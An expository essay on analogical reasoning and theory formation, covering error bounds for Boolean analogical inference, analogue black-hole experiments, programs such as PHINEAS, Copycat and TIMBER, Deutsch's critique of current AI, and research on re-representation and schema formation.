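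Affine functions are safe because two cases give the same result exactly when they differ in an even number of the features that matter. In a proportion, c and d differ in the same features as a and b, so if a and b give the same result, c and d must too. The same argument works if a and c give the same result. If neither pair does, the equation has no solution and the agent makes no prediction. This happens, for example, when the agent has tried the stairwell light with both switches down and then with each one up on its own.

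The theorem gives an agent reason to test the conclusions it draws from proportions. Causes often work only in combination, like the two keys, and any such interaction makes the function non-affine. Only 32 of the 65,536 possible functions of four features are affine. An agent can trust the inference if it knows the function is affine, but that is another local fact of the kind Norton describes, and the agent can't learn it from the proportion.

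It would help if analogical inference rarely made errors on functions that are almost affine. Couceiro, Hug and colleagues studied this case in *Behavior of Analogical Inference w.r.t. Boolean Functions* (2018). Their bound implied that if a function differs from an affine one on a fraction ε of inputs, the probability of an error is at most 4ε. *Galois theory for analogical classifiers* (2022) repeated the bound as an established result.

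Cunha, Lepage and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Analogical Inference from Boolean to Continuous Domains*, showed that the bound is false. Their counterexample is a vault with four keys that opens for only one of the 16 combinations. It differs in 1/16 of cases from a vault that never opens, which is affine, so the bound allows an error probability of 4 × 1/16, or 25%. Cunha and colleagues used a computer to check every set of known cases that leaves out the opening combination. Those that lead to a wrong prediction make up at least 42% of all possible sets. Only half of all sets leave out the opening combination, so an agent that has never seen the vault open has more than a four in five chance of holding facts that lead it to the wrong answer.

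A rare exception can therefore cause frequent errors, because agents use analogy for the cases they haven't seen. Cunha and colleagues also extended the theory to continuous quantities and derived new limits on the error for functions that change smoothly.

### Experiments on a stand-in

Sometimes an agent can't test the target at all but can run new experiments on the source. Physicists have tried this to study black holes. In the 1970s, Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should give off a faint glow, now known as Hawking radiation. Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich explain in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (2018) that the glow would be far too weak to detect against the background radiation that fills space.

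In 1981, the physicist William Unruh proposed studying a fluid instead of a black hole. If water going down a drain starts to flow faster than sound travels through it, no sound from below that point can get back up past it. Physicists call this a "dumb hole", meaning mute. Sound corresponds to light, the moving fluid to curved spacetime, and the point of no return to the edge of the black hole. Unruh showed that the equations for the two systems have the same form, so a dumb hole should give off a faint glow of sound. In 2016, Jeff Steinhauer reported detecting this effect in a Bose-Einstein condensate, a very cold gas that can behave like a fluid.

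Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, argue that a successful experiment on a fluid can make Hawking radiation in real black holes more probable. The argument needs an assumption that supports the models of both systems, because matching equations are not enough. If an agent sees no other connection between fluids and black holes, it learns only about fluids from the experiment.

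Their candidate for X is the claim that physics at very small scales makes no significant difference to the radiation. It addresses a weakness in Hawking's calculation, which relies on waves so short that the theory behind it may no longer apply. The fluid calculation has a similar weakness, because it relies on sound waves much shorter than the distance between molecules. In 2005, Unruh and Ralf Schützhold gave theoretical reasons to expect X to hold in both systems under certain conditions. Dardashti and colleagues call this a *universality argument* because it is meant to hold whatever the system is made of.

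Let M be the claim that the standard model of black holes is accurate, and E the detection of the effect in a fluid. If x is the probability of X before the experiment, E raises the probability of M by:

Δ = x(1 − x) × [P(M given X) − P(M given not X)] × [P(E given X) − P(E given not X)] / P(E)

This is positive if X is uncertain and makes both M and E more likely. Suppose x is 0.6, M has a probability of 0.9 if X is true and 0.3 if it is false, and E has a probability of 0.8 if X is true and 0.4 if it is false. These numbers are invented. Further experiments use different kinds of fluid and have the same probabilities of success:

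| Successful experiments | Probability of M |
|---|---|
| 0 | 66% |
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 3 | 85% |
| No limit | Approaches 90% |

The experiments can at most make the agent certain of X, and even then M has a probability of only 90%. Dardashti and colleagues conclude that even an extraordinarily wide range of such experiments could not settle whether black holes radiate. They also prove that if X starts out more likely than not, an experiment supports M more when the agent is less sure of the fluid model beforehand, other things being equal. A successful experiment in superfluid helium-3 could therefore support M more than one in a Bose-Einstein condensate, which physicists understand better.

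Bartha has argued that an ordinary analogy can't confirm anything in this way, because it only rearranges what the agent already knows. An analogue experiment avoids that objection, since it produces new evidence.

Crowther and colleagues object that the argument begs the question. To carry the result over from dumb holes to black holes, physicists have to assume that their theory of quantum fields in curved spacetime describes real black holes and that physics at tiny scales doesn't interfere. They say a discovery of Hawking radiation should confirm these assumptions, not depend on them, and they conclude that dumb holes provide no confirmation at all.

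The calculation treats M and X as uncertain but related, and it assumes that a single claim, X, covers both systems. An agent could instead split X into a claim about fluids and a claim about spacetime. If it sees no connection between the two, the experiment supports only the claim about fluids, and M stays at 66%. Dardashti and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't by itself validate this use of analogue experiments. The support for M depends on the theoretical case for treating fluids and spacetime alike, which experiments on fluids alone can't establish.

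## How a conjecture from analogy is tested and revised

An agent that can observe the target can test its conjecture directly. It works out what the conjecture predicts, compares the prediction with what happens, and makes a revision if the two disagree. PHINEAS, a program Brian Falkenhainer developed between 1987 and 1990, does most of this automatically. It explains physical events by analogy with events it can already explain, using SME to match them.

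### A hot brick in cold water

Falkenhainer's *A Unified Approach to Explanation and Theory Formation* describes one run of the program PHINEAS, which receives a description of a hot brick in a bucket of cold water. At first the brick is hotter than the water, and its temperature is falling while the water's is rising. Later the two temperatures are equal and constant. The description gives directions of change but no numbers, and PHINEAS has no theory of heat.

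The program stores each earlier observation with the theory that explained it and with labels for its overall pattern of behaviour. The label for the brick describes two quantities that approach each other and end up equal. The only stored observation with that label is of water flowing from a beaker through a pipe to a vial. SME then compares the two behaviours in detail. It pairs the beaker with the brick, the vial with the water in the bucket, and pressure with temperature.

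PHINEAS next retrieves the theory that explained the flow of water and copies it to the new scene. The pipe and the flowing water in that theory still have no counterpart there. For the pipe, the program searches the scene for a possible path and finds the surface where the brick touches the water. It finds no match for the flowing water, so it invents a substance, which it calls sk-water-1. This substance is a liquid in the copied theory, which contradicts the program's existing knowledge that a solid brick can't contain a liquid. PHINEAS resolves the contradiction by replacing "liquid" with a new, undefined state of matter called Phase-1.

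In the finished theory, the brick and the water both contain sk-water-1, and the more of it something contains, the hotter it is. The substance flows from the hotter object to the colder one, at a rate equal to the difference in temperature. This is a simple version of the caloric theory.

PHINEAS tests the theory by passing it to a simulator, which computes the five states the scene could be in if the theory were true, and which states can follow which. In one of them, sk-water-1 flows out of the brick, the brick cools, and the water warms up. That state leads to another in which the temperatures are equal and nothing changes. The observation shows the same sequence, so PHINEAS accepts the theory.

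This is a weak test, because PHINEAS checks the theory against the observation the theory is meant to explain, and it chose the source because the source behaved in the same way. Passing shows that the copied parts together produce the right behaviour, but not that the theory holds in a new case. The other simulated states are more informative. One implies that a cold brick in hot water would warm up. *Learning from Physical Analogies* (Falkenhainer, 1988) describes a planner that could set up this experiment by taking the brick out, heating the water on a stove, and putting the brick back. The planner completed only one example before technical problems and other commitments delayed the work.

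PHINEAS did better at explaining why alcohol disappears from an open beaker. Working with ADEPT, a program by Shankar Rajamoney that designs experiments, it formed a theory of evaporation by analogy with boiling. The theory predicted that the alcohol should cool as it evaporates, although nobody had reported its temperature. ADEPT designed a repeat of the experiment with temperature readings, which confirmed the prediction.

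### Taking heat to be a liquid

An agent can also extend an analogy beyond what its first observation requires. Falkenhainer, in *Scientific Theory Formation Through Analogical Inference*, gives the example of supposing that heat is itself a liquid, with all the properties of liquids and other physical objects. The earlier conjectures that heat is conserved and that coffee gets lighter as it cools then become further predictions to test.

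In the copied theory, all the heat that leaves the brick enters the water. The brick and the bucket can't test this conservation claim, because nothing in the scene produces new heat. Friction does produce new heat, and Count Rumford's experiments with it helped to discredit the caloric theory. Falkenhainer points out that scientists could keep the original model of flow almost unchanged, because they only had to replace the fluid with energy.

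PHINEAS did not test such extensions itself. They have no natural limit, and somebody would have had to specify which ones to explore.

### When prediction and observation disagree

A failed prediction can eliminate one of two rival conjectures. PHINEAS generated two explanations of why a beach ball stays in an upward jet of air from a vacuum cleaner. In one, the air pushes on the sides of the ball. In the other, which PHINEAS copied from its simplified knowledge of aeroplane wings, the moving air pulls on them. If the ball drifts to the right, more of the air is on its left, so pushing would drive the ball further out, while pulling would bring it back. The real ball is stable, so PHINEAS rejected the pushing explanation. Falkenhainer acknowledges that the implementation of this example was ad hoc.

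In other cases, the only promising theory fails. PHINEAS tried to explain osmosis, in which two solutions on either side of a membrane change in level and concentration. The theory of liquid flow correctly predicted both levels. But it treated the whole solution as flowing, so it predicted that the concentration on the shrinking side would stay the same. That concentration actually rises, because only the solvent passes through the membrane. The theory needed repair, the only stage of PHINEAS that Falkenhainer never finished.

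His plan for that stage uses the theory of evaporation. According to the theory, alcohol evaporates until none is left, but in a closed container it stops early. The theory must lack a condition for when evaporation can continue. Falkenhainer proposes three ways to find it:

| Method | What it looks at | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| General rules | Whatever was changing just before the alcohol stopped evaporating | Seven possible conditions, such as a minimum temperature for the alcohol or a maximum pressure for the vapour |
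| Analogy with other events | Stored events in which something decreases and stops before it reaches zero | Evaporation continues only while the vapour is below a saturation point, as in dissolving |
| Comparison with an earlier success | What the theory predicts differently for open and closed containers | A limit on the pressure of the vapour, which rises only in the closed container |

The second method can't draw on boiling or a leaking cup, because both end with nothing left. Falkenhainer prefers the saturation point to the limit on pressure because the limit would be a new, unexplained quantity. Only the general rules were running as a program at the time, so the example shows how a repair could work and isn't a result PHINEAS produced.

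### What Falkenhainer supplied

Falkenhainer tried PHINEAS on more than a dozen examples, which were variations on nine tasks. Besides the four already mentioned, the tasks covered oscillation, diffusion, ordinary liquid flow, a floating balloon, and why a metal cup can be comfortable to hold when it contains a hot drink. For the cup, PHINEAS inferred that the handle does the same job as the insulation of a styrofoam cup.

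He supplied the physical theories, the library of earlier events and their labels, and an error-free description of each new event. In the 1987 version, he also translated some of one module's output by hand so the next could read it. The runs show that a program can copy, complete and check a theory when a small library contains the right source under the right label, but not how often its conjectures would be right in a larger and messier world.

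Falkenhainer also lists as a fault that PHINEAS treats conflicts with its existing knowledge as signs of a new phenomenon, when they could be signs of a bad analogy. The invention of Phase-1 is an example. To limit the damage, the program ranks any explanation that needs no new kind of entity above one that does. It would therefore have ranked any adequate explanation without sk-water-1 above the theory of heat.

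### Simulating how people change their minds

Unlike PHINEAS, which had no earlier theory of heat to give up, people usually have an earlier theory that they also use to explain many other things. In *Computational Conceptual Change*, Friedman (2012) simulates how learners replace such theories in physics, astronomy and biology.

The clearest comparison with human learning concerns the idea of force. In *An Integrated Systems Approach to Explanation-Based Conceptual Change*, Friedman and Forbus (2010) gave ten hand-drawn comic strips of people and objects in motion to a program that started with no theory of motion. From a strip in which a boy pushes a wheelbarrow, the program might theorize that things simply move to the right. This theory fails when something in a later strip slows down and stops without hitting anything.

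The program then applies one of 20 repair rules, trying the simplest repairs first. One rule adds an unseen quantity, q, and the assumption that an object moves only while it has some q. The program can learn more about q by comparing similar strips. If a foot kicks a large ball less far than a small one, the program may infer that size reduces q. Finally, it returns to earlier strips and tries to explain them with the new theory. If it can't, it keeps the old explanation for those strips.

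After every strip, the program answered a questionnaire that psychologists had used to study children's ideas about force. It asks, for example, whether there is a force on a rock, and whether a second rock has more. An earlier study by Ioannides and Vosniadou had sorted the answers of 105 students:

| Where force comes from | Kindergarten | 4th grade | 6th grade | 9th grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
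| It is inside objects | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| It is inside objects, but moving ones have less | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| It is inside objects, and they acquire more by moving | 4 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Objects acquire it by moving | 0 | 5 | 11 | 2 |
| Objects acquire it by moving, or from a push or pull | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Only a push or pull | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gravity and other forces | 0 | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| Inconsistent answers | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

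Friedman and Forbus ran the simulation ten times with the strips in different orders. In two runs, the program started with a force that is inside objects and depends on their size. In the other eight, it started with a force that is the same whatever the object's size, an idea Ioannides and Vosniadou had not found in any student. After that, its concept of force changed in much the same order as the students', from force inside objects towards force that objects acquire. It never reached the idea of gravity, the most common answer among 9th graders.

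The simulation therefore matches the order of the later ideas better than the starting point. It doesn't match the speed at all, since children take years to make these changes. Friedman and Forbus think the program learned faster because the strips were so similar and contained so little irrelevant detail. They also estimate that their rules cover perhaps half of the rules people use. The table is limited too, because it compares different children in each grade instead of following the same children as they grow up.

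Friedman, Forbus and Sherin (2018), in *Representing, Running, and Revising Mental Models*, simulated individual students using data from interviews with 21 middle school students about why summer is warmer than winter. One student, Angela, first said that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer. The interviewer then asked whether she had heard that Australia has winter while Chicago has summer. Angela saw that this was a problem for her explanation and eventually said that the side of the Earth facing the Sun has summer.

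The program, TIMBER, starts with the beliefs that one student expressed and builds several competing explanations from them. It gives each explanation a score, which rises with every contradiction, unsupported assumption and extra mechanism, and chooses the one with the lowest score. Anything that an accepted explanation already uses adds nothing to the score, so an established theory is hard to replace until a new fact, such as the one about Australia, raises its score. Friedman and colleagues report that TIMBER gave and revised explanations much as the students did. But the researchers encoded each student's beliefs from the interviews, so the simulation tests how students combine and revise beliefs, not how they acquire them. A revision can also remove a contradiction and still be wrong, as Angela's second explanation was.

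### Using an analogy to replace a theory

An analogy can supply the new information that makes an old theory too hard to maintain. In a study of 111 Greek schoolchildren, some read an explanation of day and night that compared the Earth to gyros, meat that turns on a vertical spit beside a fire. These children were more likely to move towards the scientific explanation than those who read the same text without the comparison.

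In *Revising Domain Knowledge with Cross-Domain Analogy*, Friedman, Barbella and Forbus (2012) gave a program the same analogy, which compares day and night to the cooking of turning gyros. The program started with one of four common misconceptions, such as that the Sun enters the Earth at night. It matched the two cases and asked a human teacher to check ten pairs of corresponding elements. The teacher agreed that the cooking of one side corresponds to day. The program had also paired the turning of the gyros with the Sun's entry into the Earth, and the teacher told it to leave the Sun's entry out.

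The program computed a new mapping and copied 30 statements. These included the claims that the Earth rotates, that only rotation hides the Sun from Chicago, and that the Earth's ingredients include beef and lamb.

The statement about what hides the Sun contradicts the old explanation. The program assigns a penalty of 100 to a contradiction, 4 to a new type of mechanism and 2 to each use of a mechanism, so explaining night by rotation now had a lower total penalty. Friedman and colleagues report that the program repaired its misconceptions in this way. The beef and lamb play no part in explaining day and night, so the penalties did not lead the program to remove them.

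The program stored the copied statements alongside what it had learned from instruction and observation. This is reasonable when a teacher has chosen the analogy and checked the mapping. An agent that had found the gyros by itself would let one unchecked conjecture override another.

### Criticism by contradiction

*CTP Theory* (2019), a blog post that proposes a design for general AI based on Popper's philosophy, makes contradiction the only reason to revise anything. CTP stands for "claim", "theory" and "problem". A claim is a statement of fact, and a theory is a function that takes claims and returns a new one. The program keeps applying its theories to its claims, and it stores each result with a provenance record. If two claims directly contradict each other, it has a problem to solve. The post gives the example of a calico cat:

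| Statement | Type | Derived from |
|---|---|---|
| A. My cat is calico. | Claim | – |
| B. My cat is male. | Claim | – |
| C. All calico cats are female. | Theory | – |
| D. If something is female, it isn't male. | Theory | – |
| E. My cat is female. | Claim | C and A |
| F. My cat is not male. | Claim | D and E |

F contradicts B. The program traces F back to D and E, and E back to C and A, so the mistake must be in A, B, C or D. It then varies one of these theories and repeats the derivation. If C becomes "most calico cats are female", E no longer follows and the contradiction disappears. This happens to be a good repair, since male calico cats exist but are rare.

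The program could also have removed the contradiction by replacing C with a theory that never returns anything, but that would have lost everything useful in C. In the author's view, the most important open problem with the design is how to decide whether a variation is an acceptable replacement. Roughly, the new theory should be useful for most of what the old one was useful for, but the author did not know how to define or measure this.

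*The Current State of CTP Theory* (2020) partially explains which revisions are acceptable. The program would have *requirements*, each of which calls for a certain kind of idea, such as one that gives the position of Mars. A change is acceptable if it removes the contradiction and leaves no requirement unmet. This explains why scientists kept Newton's theory of gravity for decades after they noticed that it gave the wrong orbit for Mercury. No other theory met the same requirements until Einstein's general relativity.

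As stated, the rule would still accept "all calico cats except mine are female", which answers every question about other people's cats. Deutsch's "hard to vary" test might exclude it, because the exception could name any cat. The proposal also doesn't yet specify what form requirements take, where they come from, or how the program knows that an idea meets one. It is therefore not detailed enough to code, and there are no runs to compare with those of PHINEAS.

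The proposal also differs from PHINEAS in how it finds new ideas. It changes the code of a theory blindly, or inserts pieces of other theories. It must be able to reach every function a computer can calculate, so the search is enormous. Suppose a theory consists of 20 symbols, and each could be any of 50. Then 980 versions differ from it in one symbol and 456,190 differ in two, and most of them are useless. To turn the theory of water flow into the theory of heat, PHINEAS had to change many parts at once, replacing pressure with temperature, the pipe with a surface, and water with an unknown substance. The mapping made these changes consistent with each other, which blind variation would almost never do.

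Analogy is more likely than blind variation to produce a theory that makes sense, because a theory with the same structure already works somewhere else. But with either method, the agent can't know in advance which ideas are true. Analogy can also reach only the structures in the agent's memory. An agent could try analogies first and, when those run out, vary its theories blindly.

### Deciding what to blame

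A contradiction shows that something is wrong but not what. Suppose an agent has inferred from traffic on a narrowed road that a thinner metal bar would carry less heat from the coffee to the ice. It tries a thinner bar, and the coffee cools just as fast as before. The mistake could be in any of four places:

| Possible mistake | What it would mean here | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The observation | Most of the heat escapes into the air, so the cooling of the coffee says little about the bar. | Insulate the cup and repeat the test. |
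| The source theory | Narrowing a road doesn't always reduce traffic, because a quiet road has room to spare. | Count the cars on a quiet road before and after narrowing it. |
| The mapping | The width of the road corresponds to something else, such as the material of the bar. | Change the material and keep the thickness the same. |
| The copied statement | The agent understands roads and has paired the right things, but heat doesn't behave like traffic in this respect. | Rule out the other three. |

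Each kind of mistake has occurred in a real case. In osmosis, the mapping paired the flowing water with the whole solution instead of the solvent. The people who learned about electricity from reservoirs had the wrong theory of reservoirs. The false claim that heat is conserved was derived from a true claim about water. An analogy can also lead to faulty observations. Friedman and Forbus mention early studies of heat in which people measured how fast the mercury in a thermometer moved instead of where it stopped, because they were used to measuring motion.

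Probabilities can help an agent decide where to look first. Suppose that before the test, the chance of a mistake was 10% for the observation, 5% for the source theory, 20% for the mapping and 30% for the copied statement. These numbers are invented. If the mistakes are independent and any one of them would make the prediction fail, then after a failure:

P(mistake in part i) = pᵢ / [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)]

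The chances rise to 19%, 10%, 38% and 58%. They add up to more than 100% because several parts can be wrong at once. All four rise by the same factor, so the failure by itself gives the agent no new reason to suspect one part more than another. The agent needs further tests to find such a reason. Falkenhainer also doubts that anyone knows how to obtain such probabilities for the parts of a theory.

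An agent can find a faulty mapping by comparing it with mappings that have worked before. Klenk and Forbus (2013) had a program store the correspondences from its successful analogies and required later analogies between the same fields to be consistent with them. This improved the program's performance and prevented some kinds of failure.

The effort a check takes matters as well as its chance of finding a mistake. In the coffee example, the copied statement is the most likely to be wrong, but the agent can reject it only after ruling out the other explanations. Insulating the cup takes only a minute, which is one reason to start there. Falkenhainer also points out that several causes can affect the same quantity, so a quantity that doesn't change as predicted may be responding to something the theory leaves out. Once the cup is insulated, the coffee stays hot for longer with the thinner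 bar. The agent can therefore keep its conjecture, but it now has to explain how heat escapes into the air without a bar to carry it.

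## How cases are redescribed and new concepts formed

An agent can learn from a test that its conjecture about heat is false, but it doesn't get new terms for describing heat that way. In most of the programs described so far, a person chose the terms. One objection is therefore that analogy only rearranges what an agent already has, and that whoever described the two cases so that they would match made the real discovery.

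### Who writes the descriptions

In the water and heat example, the researchers' choice of description helped SME find the analogy. They represented the coffee being hotter than the ice cube as GREATER(TEMPERATURE(coffee), TEMPERATURE(ice cube)), which has the same form as their statement about pressure. They could have written HOTTER-THAN(coffee, ice cube) instead. SME matches relations only if they have the same label, so it would still have matched the two flows, but it would have had no basis for pairing temperature with pressure, the pairing central to the conjecture.

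Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) object that programs like SME use "very small representations that have the relevant information selected". In their view, the hard part of an analogy is working out what is relevant in a situation and how to describe it, which they call *high-level perception*. They also criticise BACON, a program that rediscovered Kepler's law relating a planet's distance from the Sun to the time it takes to orbit. BACON received the relevant numbers in a table, while Kepler had to find out which of many kinds of data mattered.

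Chalmers and colleagues conclude from this that perception can't be separated from the rest of thinking, even in principle, and that SME therefore can't be defended by saying that another module will one day supply the descriptions.

### Deutsch's argument about explanations

The physicist David Deutsch makes a broader objection. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, reserves the word "thinking" for processes that can create explanations, and argues that no existing program thinks. Suppose someone who has never seen a fire being lit watches a stranger cut a groove in some wood and put dry kindling in it. To copy the stranger intelligently, the observer has to guess what the groove is for. Updating probabilities as evidence comes in can't produce that guess. If the observer has considered only carving a bowl and trapping insects, then lighting a fire has a probability of zero,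 and no evidence can raise it:

P(fire given evidence) = P(evidence given fire) × 0 / P(evidence) = 0

The observer could reserve some probability for "something else", which allows that an idea may be missing but doesn't identify it. A program could instead start with every hypothesis that can be written in some programming language, but it would then face the same enormous search as a program that varies its theories blindly.

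Deutsch also argues that creative thought has no fixed goal. Programmers made chess engines stronger by confining their search more and more narrowly to moves likely to lead to checkmate, but a person can borrow an idea from another interest, play for the most interesting position, or invent a new game. Objectives are ideas too, and people create and improve them as they go. He concludes that programmers will have to stop defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. Deutsch's *Creative blocks* gives the example of a program meant to explain dark matter. Its programmers couldn't specify the task by listing acceptable explanations, because they would have to create those explanations first.

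A programmer can write a test without knowing what will pass it, so that example proves less than it seems to. Falkenhainer's PHINEAS accepts any theory whose simulated behaviour matches an observation, and the theory of heat that passed included a substance that was in neither the scene nor the program's memory. The point about goals is harder to answer, because PHINEAS could not decide that its test was too weak or that another question about the brick was more interesting.

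Deutsch has since applied the argument to large language models. In Sana's podcast interview *The beginning of infinity*, he calls them very useful and estimates that they let him write about twice as fast, but he thinks they lead in almost the opposite direction from general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he nevertheless accepts a test proposed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. A model would pass if it solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it.

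### Copycat

Melanie Mitchell and Douglas Hofstadter wrote the program Copycat to show how an agent could build its descriptions while it makes an analogy. Copycat works only on strings of letters. In a typical problem, abc changes to abd, and the program must change xyz in the same way. It starts with little more than the letters and their positions. The program has three main parts.

Its *concept network* contains ideas such as "successor", "leftmost", "last letter of the alphabet" and "opposite". A concept becomes more active when the program finds an example of it. Links join related concepts, and the shorter the link, the more readily the program substitutes one concept for the other. When "opposite" is active, for instance, the link between "leftmost" and "rightmost" shortens.

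The program describes and compares letter strings using small processes called *codelets*. One might record that b follows a, another might propose that a, b and c form a group, and a third might pair the c in abc with the z in xyz. The program picks the next codelet at random, but favours more urgent ones. Many of the proposed structures conflict, and a stronger one can displace a weaker one. When a concept is active, the program adds codelets that look for more examples of it.

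The *temperature* measures how badly the current structures fit together. When it is high, the program chooses almost at random and tries unlikely ideas. As the structures become more coherent, the temperature falls and the program becomes more likely to keep them.

Copycat usually describes the change from abc to abd as "replace the rightmost letter with its successor". Applied to ijk, this rule gives ijl. It can't be applied to xyz, because Copycat's alphabet doesn't start again at a, so z has no successor. A simple solution is to describe the change as "replace the rightmost letter with d", which gives xyd.

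The inventive answer comes from describing xyz differently. When the program fails to find a successor, its temperature rises and the concept of z becomes very active, followed by "last letter of the alphabet". The string abc contains the first letter of the alphabet, and "first" and "last" are opposites. If a codelet pairs a with z, the other correspondences can reverse too:

| abc | xyz |
|---|---|
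| Starts from a, the first letter of the alphabet | Starts from z, the last letter of the alphabet |
| a is on the left | z is on the right |
| Reading rightwards, each letter is the successor of the one before | Reading leftwards, each letter is the predecessor of the one before |
| Replace the rightmost letter with its successor | Replace the leftmost letter with its predecessor |

Replacing the leftmost letter, x, with its predecessor, w, gives wyz. In Mitchell's runs, Copycat gave xyd far more often than wyz, but it tended to finish at a lower temperature when it found wyz, which means the structures behind that answer fitted together better.

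Copycat described xyz as a string that runs backwards from z because it was comparing xyz with abc. The input didn't include that description, and Copycat might have described the same letters differently beside another string. A program that received a fixed left-to-right description would have missed the answer. However, Copycat built its description from parts that its designers chose for this small world. Mitchell and Hofstadter had put "opposite", "last" and "predecessor" into the network, along with the links between them. Burns (1995), in a review of Hofstadter's book *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, notes the potential criticism that the designer also writes the codelets in advance.

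### The reply from the structure-mapping side

Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998), in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, agree that building descriptions and comparing them affect each other, but argue that the two can still be separated. An agent can describe a little, compare, and then use the comparison to describe more. PHINEAS, for example, looks for a counterpart to the pipe only after SME has matched the cooling brick with the flow of water.

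Forbus and colleagues also dispute the claim that their descriptions contain only what is relevant. The water and heat descriptions include flat tops and diameters, which produce misleading matches, so SME has to find a match that scores higher. Some of SME's inputs are much larger than Copycat's, and in several projects other programs wrote many of the inputs. Forbus and colleagues find "high-level perception" attractive as a metaphor but too vague as a technical proposal.

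PHINEAS is good evidence against the claim that no program can treat description and comparison as separate steps. It does less to address the complaint about hand-built descriptions, because Falkenhainer supplied the vocabulary and the labels that led the program to the right source. The same complaint applies to Copycat, so the dispute is partly about where designers should put their knowledge. SME's designers put it in the descriptions, so the same matching procedure works on physics and on fables, while Copycat's designers put it in concepts and codelets that apply only to letter strings.

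### Redescribing relations that don't match

An agent can overcome a poor choice of words by *re-representation*, which means redescribing a case so that relations that didn't match now do. Gentner and Wolff (2000), in *Metaphor and Knowledge Change*, discuss two methods. An agent with a hierarchy of relations can replace two different relations with the nearest one that covers both. For example, it might replace both "stab" and "destroy" with "harm". It can also break a relation into parts:

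| Original statement | After re-representation |
|---|---|
| HOTTER-THAN(coffee, ice cube) | GREATER(TEMPERATURE(coffee), TEMPERATURE(ice cube)) |
| ANGRIER-THAN(Ann, Bob) | GREATER(ANGER(Ann), ANGER(Bob)) |

The first row is the step the researchers took for SME when they wrote the description of the coffee. An agent that can take this step itself can start with HOTTER-THAN and still conjecture that a temperature difference drives the flow. The two rows together let an agent compare anger with heat.

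Re-representation needs limits, because at a high enough level of abstraction every relation becomes "is connected with" and anything matches anything. Gentner and Wolff suggest redescribing a relation only when its neighbours already match. In the coffee example, the two flows match, and the flow of water is connected to a comparison of pressures. That gives the agent a reason to try redescribing HOTTER-THAN instead of some unrelated fact.

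Children seem to learn to redescribe cases. In a 1996 study that Gentner and Wolff describe, Kotovsky and Gentner showed four-year-olds a symmetrical pattern, such as a small circle between two large ones, and asked which of two others was most like it. The children reliably chose the other symmetrical pattern only if it varied in the same property, such as size, and in the same direction. If one pattern varied in size and the other in shade, they chose at random. But children who worked through the easy pairs first did much better on the hard ones than children who saw the same pairs in mixed order. Gentner and Wolff propose that young children store "bigger than" and "darker than" as unrelated ideas, and that repeated easy comparisons help them separate the idea of "greater" from the property being compared. Kandaswamy (2016) developed a computational model of how comparison and language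 might drive this change.

The children might simply have learned to attend to symmetry, so researchers have looked for more direct evidence that comparison alters a stored description. *Effects of Analogical Processing* had people judge whether pairs of short passages were analogous and later read altered versions of the passages. *Evidence of analogical re-representation from a change detection task* (2019) calls the earlier evidence only suggestive and reports two further experiments. If comparing two texts has changed how someone remembers a relation, that person should find it hard to spot a new wording that fits the changed memory. The results indicated that the relations themselves had changed in people's minds.

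In *Evidence for Re-Representation through Changes in Perceived Similarity*, Day and Asmuth (2017) report two experiments in which people judged a case's similarity to new cases differently after comparing it with another case. Their paper *Re-representation in comparison and similarity* reports additional work to rule out the possibility that people had merely been primed to think of certain relations.

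These experiments support the claim that comparison changes descriptions, but they don't show how. People might break relations into parts, as in the table, or they might recall a category they already have, such as "rescue", that fits both cases. Only the first method could give an agent a relation it had never used separately before.

Redescription may also help an agent find distant sources. Gentner and Wolff report a 1994 study by Clement, Mawby and Giles, in which people were more often reminded of an earlier case if its relations were worded the same way as in the new case. The wording mattered little when people saw both cases together, presumably because they could then redescribe them. An agent that describes its cases in uniform terms should therefore retrieve more of them.

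### Keeping what two cases share

When an agent keeps only the structure that two cases share, it can later apply the resulting schema to new cases. In an unpublished study by Gentner and Koenig, which Gentner and Wolff describe, people rated how similar pairs of proverbs were. Some pairs had related meanings, such as "All that glitters is not gold" and the proverb about not judging a book by its cover. Others shared only a topic, such as horses. People who had compared proverbs with related meanings later gave more abstract interpretations of new proverbs with the same theme, while those who had compared proverbs about horses tended to interpret the new ones concretely.

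A schema can become a scientific concept. The idea of a wave began with water, and people who extended it to sound had to drop the requirement that waves travel through a liquid. Physicists who extended it to light also had to drop the requirement of a medium, since light travels through a vacuum. The concept became less specific as it covered more cases, and what remained was a set of relations, such as the way two waves can reinforce or cancel each other.

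Hofstadter instead treats a concept as a bundle of analogies with no sharp boundary. People call the dry region beyond a mountain range its "rain shadow", and they would understand "snow shadow" as the bare patch under a tree after a snowfall. A war casts a kind of shadow when the people it killed leave fewer descendants. These uses resemble one another, but a single description that covers them all would be hard to write. This is a problem for schemas, which need such a description. It matters less for scientific terms like "wave", where what the cases share can be written as equations.

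*Anti-unification* is a way to calculate what two descriptions share. It keeps the parts that are the same and replaces the parts that differ with variables. The aim is the *least general generalisation*, which keeps as much detail as possible while still covering both cases. The water and the coffee give this result, in which the capital letters Q, S, P, V, W, X and Y are variables:

| | Comparison | Flow |
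|---|---|---|
| Water | GREATER(PRESSURE(beaker), PRESSURE(vial)) | FLOW(beaker, vial, water, pipe) |
| Heat | GREATER(TEMPERATURE(coffee), TEMPERATURE(ice cube)) | FLOW(coffee, ice cube, heat, bar) |
| Simple anti-unification | GREATER(V, W) | FLOW(X, Y, S, P) |
| With variables for functions | GREATER(Q(X), Q(Y)) | FLOW(X, Y, S, P) |

PRESSURE(beaker) and TEMPERATURE(coffee) begin with different functions, so the simple method replaces each such pair with a single variable without comparing their arguments. In the result, one thing is greater than another and something flows, but nothing shows that the two facts concern the same places. The last row uses Q for the function itself, so it keeps the useful part, which is that some quantity is greater at X than at Y and something flows from X to Y. Replacing X with the beaker, Y with the vial, Q with pressure, S with water and P with the pipe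 recovers the original description of the water.

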